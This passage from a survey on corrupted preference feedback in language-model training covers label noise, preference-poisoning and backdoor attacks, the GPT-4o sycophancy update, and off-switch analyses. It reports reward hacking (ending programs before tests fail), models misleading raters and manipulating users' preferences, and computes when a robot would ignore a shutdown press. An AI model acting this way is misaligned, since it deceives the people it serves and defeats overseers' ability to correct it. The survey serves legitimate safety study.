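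*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on answer length. The table shows how often Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, ranked HH-RLHF test pairs correctly. Dr.DPO is a DPO variant designed to tolerate noisy labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
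| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of preference labels according to length harmed plain DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO handled length-dependent flips at the 10% rate, but when the rate rose to 40% it did worse than random guessing because it learned the pattern in the errors.

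### Staged attacks

An attacker can choose the most harmful errors, so corrupting a very small share of the data may be enough to do harm. All the attacks described here were experiments that researchers ran on their own copies of models and data.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, studied backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Attacks on DPO succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while attacks on RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed at least 4%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, report complete success with 0.3% of the data poisoned in their most extreme case. By contrast, randomly flipping 0.5% of preferences would lower a 90% preference only to 89.6%.

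Other attacks aim at a visible change in behaviour. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets to make models more long-winded. Across three models, the average answer grew 25% to 163% longer. With 8% to 30% fewer flips, answers were still at least 27% longer, although the effect halved in one case.

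There are also limits on what an attacker can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a minimum number of flips for DPO with fixed features. Let g be the gradient that the clean data would produce if the model already followed the attacker's target policy. Training will settle on that policy only if the flips cancel g. One flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

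‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With β = 0.1 and a length of 10, that is 50 flips. A developer could use the bound to rule out some attacks by a contractor who labelled only 40 pairs. It can't show that an attack with 50 flips would work, because the available labels may not combine in the right way.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that detection, the usual defence against other kinds of poisoning, was ineffective against planted preference pairs. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect of the attack, and this defence doesn't require anyone to recognise a false label.

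### A biased rating in deployment

Failures in deployment can occur without accidental errors or attackers. In one well-documented case, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

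According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift. The company doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

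The tests before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That response also consisted partly of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias towards agreeable replies would have made a worse model look better in both training and testing.

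This corruption came from a bias that users shared, so more ratings would not have removed it. Training made it worse by steering the model towards the kind of reply that users overrated. OpenAI doesn't report that the model changed the users' standards, so it isn't a clear case of tampering.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users come to regret the flattery, but it would help less with someone like the user hooked on the assistant's game, who may keep giving sincere 5s for months.

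### Models that influence their own feedback

Most of the clear evidence of tampering comes from staged experiments. REALab gave agents blocks that controlled their feedback, and the MONA experiments let a language model write the tests that its own code had to pass. Wu also cites evidence that RLHF itself can train models to mislead people. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made a model better at convincing raters who had little time to check its answers, but no better at the task.

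In 2025, for example, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that, while learning to program, found ways to pass tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. This happened during ordinary training, not in a staged experiment or in use by customers.

Neither decoupled approval nor MONA would prevent that trick. The code that earns the false reward is also the code being evaluated, so a randomly chosen query about it would still get a false pass, and the agent needs no later step to benefit.

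### Fifty flips, scattered or concentrated

To compare the methods, suppose an assistant has 1,000 preference labels, 100 on each of ten topics. Every label compares a better answer with a worse one, and 90% of people prefer the better answer on each topic. Corruption then reverses 50 of the labels, or 5%. If the corruption is accidental, those 50 are random. If it is hostile, an attacker picks all 50 from the labels that favour the better answer on one topic.

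| Share for the better answer | Random flips, average topic | Attack, target topic | Attack, every other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded | 86% | 40% | 90% |
| Corrected with ε = 0.05 | 90% | 39% | 94% |
| Possible range if up to 50 flips could be anywhere | 36–100% | 0–90% | 40–100% |
| Possible range if each topic has at most 5 flips | 81–91% | 35–45% | 85–95% |

The attack barely shows in the total, since the better answer wins 86% of all labels in the accidental case and 85% in the hostile one.

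**Correcting with one flip rate.** The overall flip rate is correct in both cases. When flips are random, the correction recovers the true share, (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.90. On the target topic it gives (0.40 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.39, which is slightly worse than no correction, because the formula moves every share away from one half and so exaggerates the false majority.

**Weighing suspect labels.** A learner fitted to each topic separately will treat the 40 correct labels on the target topic as likely errors, because they are in the minority. A learner that generalises from the other nine topics initially gives the better answer a 90% chance. The weighting formula from RE-PO and similar methods then gives each label for the worse answer a 32% chance of being a flip, which puts the estimated share for the better answer at 59%. But if the learner refits its prediction to the topic's own labels,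 the estimate falls to 43% on the next pass and eventually settles at 39%.

A separate flip rate for each topic would limit the damage. Xu and colleagues estimate a flip probability for each pair from its features, which could include the topic. Half of the labels on the target topic are false, and a label with a flip probability of one half has no effect on training. The learner would therefore learn no preference on that topic, which is better than learning a false one.

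**Allowing for the worst case.** A learner that allows for 50 flips anywhere can't settle any single topic in either case, because every range in that row of the table includes 50%. Even 100 labels out of 100 for one answer wouldn't prove that most people prefer it. But reversing the majority on two topics would take more than 50 flips, so at most one recorded majority is false. Following the record therefore gives the right answer on at least nine topics out of ten, though it still gives the attacker's answer on the one topic they care about.

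With a tighter limit of five flips per topic, the learner reaches a definite answer on every topic. That answer is right for the typical randomly corrupted topic, but on the target topic the learner becomes certain of the wrong answer.

Trimming doesn't solve this either. Trim-K, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes the pairs whose labels could do the most harm, whichever answer those labels favour. If all 50 removed pairs come from the target topic and are otherwise a random selection, about 20 of the remaining labels favour the better answer and 30 favour the worse one. The topic then has less influence on training, but most of its labels are still wrong.

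An agent that infers the cause of corruption by comparing explanations can at least detect that something is unusual about the target topic, because random flips at 5% would almost never turn a 90% share into 40%. Someone may have reversed the labels, or people may really have different preferences on this topic. If both explanations predict the labels equally well, the agent's conclusion depends on its prior beliefs.

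**Rechecking labels.** Suppose the developer picks ten labels at random on each topic and checks them against records of the raters' original choices that the attacker can't alter. On the target topic, the chance of finding at least two flips is 99%. On a topic where each label has a 5% chance of being a flip, it is 9%. With ten such topics, though, there is a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three flips lowers that to 11% and still catches the attack 95% of the time. The developer could then recheck the other 90 labels on the suspect topic, for a total of 190 rechecks.

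Ten rechecks per topic are enough only because half of the target topic's labels are false. Telling a 5% flip rate from a 10% one, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take about 290 rechecks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about monitoring annotators, who are harder to tell apart when their answers are more alike.

Without reliable records, the developer would have to ask people again, but raters asked to confirm a recorded label would probably miss most flips. Wu had participants choose between two answers and then justify their choice. On some trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just turned down.

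New raters who can't see the recorded label avoid that problem, but they bring ordinary differences of opinion. If 90% of people prefer the better answer, a new opinion contradicts the recorded label 58% of the time on the target topic and 21% of the time on a randomly corrupted one. Ten new opinions on a randomly corrupted topic would include at least two contradictions 66% of the time, so the developer would need a higher threshold or more raters.

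Decoupled feedback changes none of these results, because the agent didn't cause the label flips. The attacker flips labels on the target topic regardless of what the agent was doing when it asked for them.

It would matter if the agent's own behaviour caused the false labels. Suppose that whenever the assistant flatters the user while discussing the target topic, the next label favours the worse answer, whichever pair it concerns. If the next question is always about the same topic, 50 such labels leave the better answer with only 45% of that topic's labels. If the assistant instead asks about a topic chosen at random, each of the ten topics gets about five of the false labels. The better answer then has about 86% of the labels on every topic, and a simple majority vote picks it on all ten.

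### Methods and causes

Each entry in the table gives the assumption on which it depends.

| Method | Random error | Shared bias | Outside attacker | The agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with one flip rate | Works if ε is right and the same for every pair | Fails, since it assumes errors have no direction | Works only if the attacker picks labels at random | Works only if the actions corrupt all labels equally often |
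| Filtering or weighing suspect labels | Works if the model's early predictions are mostly right | Fails if the model learns the bias as a pattern | Works if honest labels on similar pairs outweigh the false ones | Works only while most of the feedback is honest |
| Flip probability for each pair | Works if the error model is accurate | Works if the learner measures what causes the bias | Works if the attack follows features that the learner measures | Works if those features capture the agent's influence |
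| Worst-case limit on corruption | Safe but cautious if errors stay within the limit | Safe but cautious if the bias affects few enough labels | Limits the damage if the limit is right and honest data cover good behaviour | Fails if the agent can push corruption past the limit |
| Quantilisation | Limits the loss if good options are common and few are corrupt | Fails if the bias inflates many options | Limits the loss if the attacker can corrupt only a few options | Limits the loss if the agent can't create more corrupt options |
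| Inference through a model of the corruption | Works if the assumed error rates are right | Works if the model includes the bias | Works if the model includes the attack and other evidence can confirm it | Works if the agent knows how its actions affect feedback |
| Decoupled approval | No protection, but errors average out if they are independent | No protection if the bias depends on the query | No protection if the attacker chooses which queries to corrupt | Works if corruption adds the same amount to every query |
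| MONA | No protection, but errors average out if they are independent | No protection if the overseer shares the bias | No protection if the attacker can alter the approval | Removes the incentive to corrupt later ratings if approval doesn't depend on later outcomes |
| Trusted rechecks | Measure ε if the checked labels are typical | Reveal the bias if the checkers don't share it | Reveal the attack if they cover its target and the attacker can't alter them | Reveal tampering if the agent can't influence the checkers |

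## When an odd answer is a real preference

If 60 of 100 people choose answer A and 40 choose B, we can't tell from the labels whether 40 people really prefer B or everyone prefers A and 40% of the labels were flipped. A designer who assumes the labels were flipped will train the model as if all 100 people preferred A. Every method for handling corruption needs a true preference to compare the feedback with, and sometimes the dispute is about what that preference is or whose it is.

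### People who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. The rater's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool labels anonymously. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Every label accurately reports the rater's preference, but training on the labels teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a lot.

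For example, suppose 60% of users value answer A at 6 and answer B at 5, while the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 9.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority of labels | A, with 60% of the labels |
| Maximise average welfare | B, worth 6.6 on average against 4.0 for A |
| Remove minority labels as outliers | A, with 100% of the remaining labels |
| Protect the worse-off group | B, which gives them 5 instead of 1 |
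| Give each group its preferred answer | A for some and B for others, worth 7.2 on average |

We can't tell from the labels that B has the higher average, because people would make the same choices if the majority cared strongly and the minority mildly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone, however many there are. Numerical ratings would help if everyone used the scale in the same way, but a user who wants B can exaggerate by rating A at zero.

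With more than two answers, the winner can also depend on which other answers people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. If we add an answer C that the majority likes least and the minority ranks between B and A, A scores 0.6 because it beats both B and C 60% of the time. B scores 0.7 because it beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win again, so adversarial corruption can come from ordinary users.

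Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. For half of HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. They propose predicting a range of scores for each reply, since a wide range suggests that hidden context matters. Ranking replies by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

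### How much disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to taste or unclear requests. They also checked whether reward models reflect these disagreements. A model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 ratings predicted a gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed about the pair, and 1.22 points when they disagreed. Training a chatbot with such a model would push it almost as strongly towards one side of a divided question as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

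Asking people to pick a single winner can also hide their agreement that other answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people who judged them. This is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, though, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same result for about 80% of the prompts. Their written reasons, some of which drew on local customs and practical concerns, are better evidence.

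Some odd answers reflect no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They attributed 57% to people with no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so these percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

An agent can check an odd answer without consulting the majority by asking the same person again. Suppose 10% of answers are slips. Someone who chose B by accident will choose it again 10% of the time, while someone who prefers B will do so 90% of the time. A repeated B therefore multiplies the odds of a real preference by nine. But a rater will also repeat an answer that comes from a stable bias, or from consistently taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designer meant something else.

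### What filters remove

Filters usually compare a label with other people's labels, or with a model trained on them. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, gives the example of annotators who value emotional support and so choose against the "true preference", and counts their choices as noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, accept that minority labels for images include "valid but niche preferences" as well as mistakes. When they asked 25 people about one pair of images, 7 agreed with the recorded label. Their method still gives less weight to both kinds of minority label.

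Suspect labels can make up a large share of a dataset. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, an error-detection tool flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as potentially wrong. Keeping every conflicting label can also do harm. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught the models to rely on superficial features such as text format.

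Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured what developers lose by removing disagreement. They collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who disagreed on 85% of the replies. They then trained seven language models to be less toxic, combining the ratings in five ways.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
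|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement removed most of the data, which may explain the last result. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both turn several ratings of a reply into one. But averaging keeps some information about how strongly people objected that a majority vote discards.

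*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter in reverse. To learn what is distinctive about one country's preferences, the researchers keep only the labels that contradict a reward model trained on broad public data. Training on those labels alone made the model contrarian. Its accuracy on each country's own test labels, averaged over seven countries, fell to 47%, compared with 62% after ordinary training. The researchers raised it to 63% by giving the strongest contradictions the least weight, reasoning that these were the most likely to be errors. As a result, a minority's most distinctive views have little influence even in a method designed to learn them.

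Another option is to keep the conflicting labels and make the model less confident. Kim and colleagues count human subjectivity as noise, but their worst-case method moves the training target towards indifference when the vote is split. With their uncertainty parameter at 0.04, a model that favours A would train on a 60% preference for A as if it were 50.2%, and on a 95% preference as if it were 91%. In the two-group example, the model would learn to be almost neutral between A and B. The method needs several votes per pair, because with a single yes-or-no label it becomes ordinary DPO.

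### Preferences that the agent changes

A person can also disagree with their earlier self. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The later request could be a lapse or a change of mind. The assistant could also have caused it by soothing her worries about health, having learned that this makes her more satisfied than reminding her of them.

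Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's state of mind. The agent's actions can change θ. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. If Bob is already a believer and the system follows his initial preferences, it will keep him one.

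The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The agent shouldn't gain by changing a standard that is already fixed | Early preferences become permanent, even if the person would have outgrown them |
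| The person as they would have become without the agent | People change anyway | The agent can't help them develop better preferences than they would have had |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | This rules out influence | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | An agent that doesn't look ahead can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, as clickbait does |
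| One privileged version of the person, such as a better-informed one | Some preferences deserve more trust | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, with a veto for any that would prefer the agent to do nothing | No version is worse off than without the agent | If the versions disagree, the agent may have to do nothing |

Kumar and colleagues define true reward by a person's idealised preferences before any manipulation, which combines the person at the start with a privileged version of that person. This standard settles the case of the addictive game, but it works less well for Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, treating his complaints as irrelevant.

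The mathematics doesn't settle which standard is right. If the example replaced conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob dislikes at first and later enjoys, many people would want the agent to influence him, even though the numbers would be the same. An uninfluenceable learning process also leaves this choice open, because it stops the agent from choosing its own goal but a designer still has to decide which version of Bob the goal refers to. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that designers may have to settle for acceptable trade-offs.

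### Orders that look like mistakes

An order to stop is also feedback, and an agent that treats feedback as noisy evidence may decide that the order is a mistake. The usual model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U to the human, but the robot doesn't know U. If the human always decides correctly, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least as much as the robot could get by deciding alone, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

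This incentive depends on the human being fairly reliable and the robot being uncertain. Suppose the action is worth 2 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, and the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting for the human to decide is worth 1.52, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 1%, acting is worth 1.88 and waiting is worth 1.77, so it bypasses the human.

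A robot in the second position would also ignore the switch if someone pressed it. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the probability of harm from 1% to only 8%, and the action is still worth 1.0 on average. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds more generally that a robot has less reason to accept being switched off when it is too sure of what a human wants and knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

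A second press would change the robot's decision if it regarded the human's errors as independent. The probability of harm would rise to 45%, and the action would be worth −3.4. If the robot attributed the first press to a lasting misunderstanding, it would learn almost nothing from the second.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives counterexamples in which a robot learns what people value, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but a programmer has made a mistake in the set of reward functions it considers or in their prior probabilities. For instance, the robot's action might harm someone's privacy when no reward function in the set includes privacy. The robot then gives harm a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule leaves it at zero however many times people press the off switch. People who notice the mistake can't correct it with the switch, because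 the robot interprets every press through the same mistaken assumptions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because people know something it doesn't has a reason to learn what they know by watching them, questioning them and studying their past choices. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new when someone presses its off switch, so it has no further reason to obey. It may still be unsure what people want, but that uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the press could reduce it. The robot will do whatever seems best on average, even if people object.

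One reply is that this would be harmless if the robot's model were right. The model would already include any information the press could provide, and the robot would override people only when they were making a mistake by their own standards. On this view, the danger comes from wrong models, as in Carey's examples. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should therefore never completely rule out a possible preference. In the example above, six independent presses would stop the robot even if its prior probability of harm were one in a million. But this works only if the designer includes the relevant possibility and the robot treats the presses as independent.

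Another reply is to make the robot more obedient than its beliefs justify. Milli and colleagues, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), show that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. A wrong model can remove that advantage, so they suggest erring on the side of obedience. Carey goes further and recommends systems whose response to a shutdown command depends on one small, verified component instead of the robot's whole model of human values. The drawback is that such a system also obeys a shutdown command given by accident, or by a stranger who gets access to the switch.

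A filter for noisy labels makes the same calculation as the robot. If 10% of labels are flipped and the model gives a recorded choice a 1% chance, the weighting formula used with language models gives that label an 8% chance of being right, the same figure as for the press. RIME goes further and reverses the least plausible labels. If the model has confidently learned something false, many of the labels RIME reverses will be ones that would have corrected the mistake.

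The filter's mistakes are also less likely to be corrected than the robot's. Each pair has only one label, so there is no second press, and no one sees that the learner has overruled a person. Suppose 1,000 labels each have an 8% chance of being right. Deleting them all would remove about 920 errors and 80 real corrections. A developer could instead ask a second person about each pair without showing them the recorded label. If the two people agreed and their errors were independent, the chance that the label was right would rise from 8% to 45%, too high to delete it as an obvious mistake.
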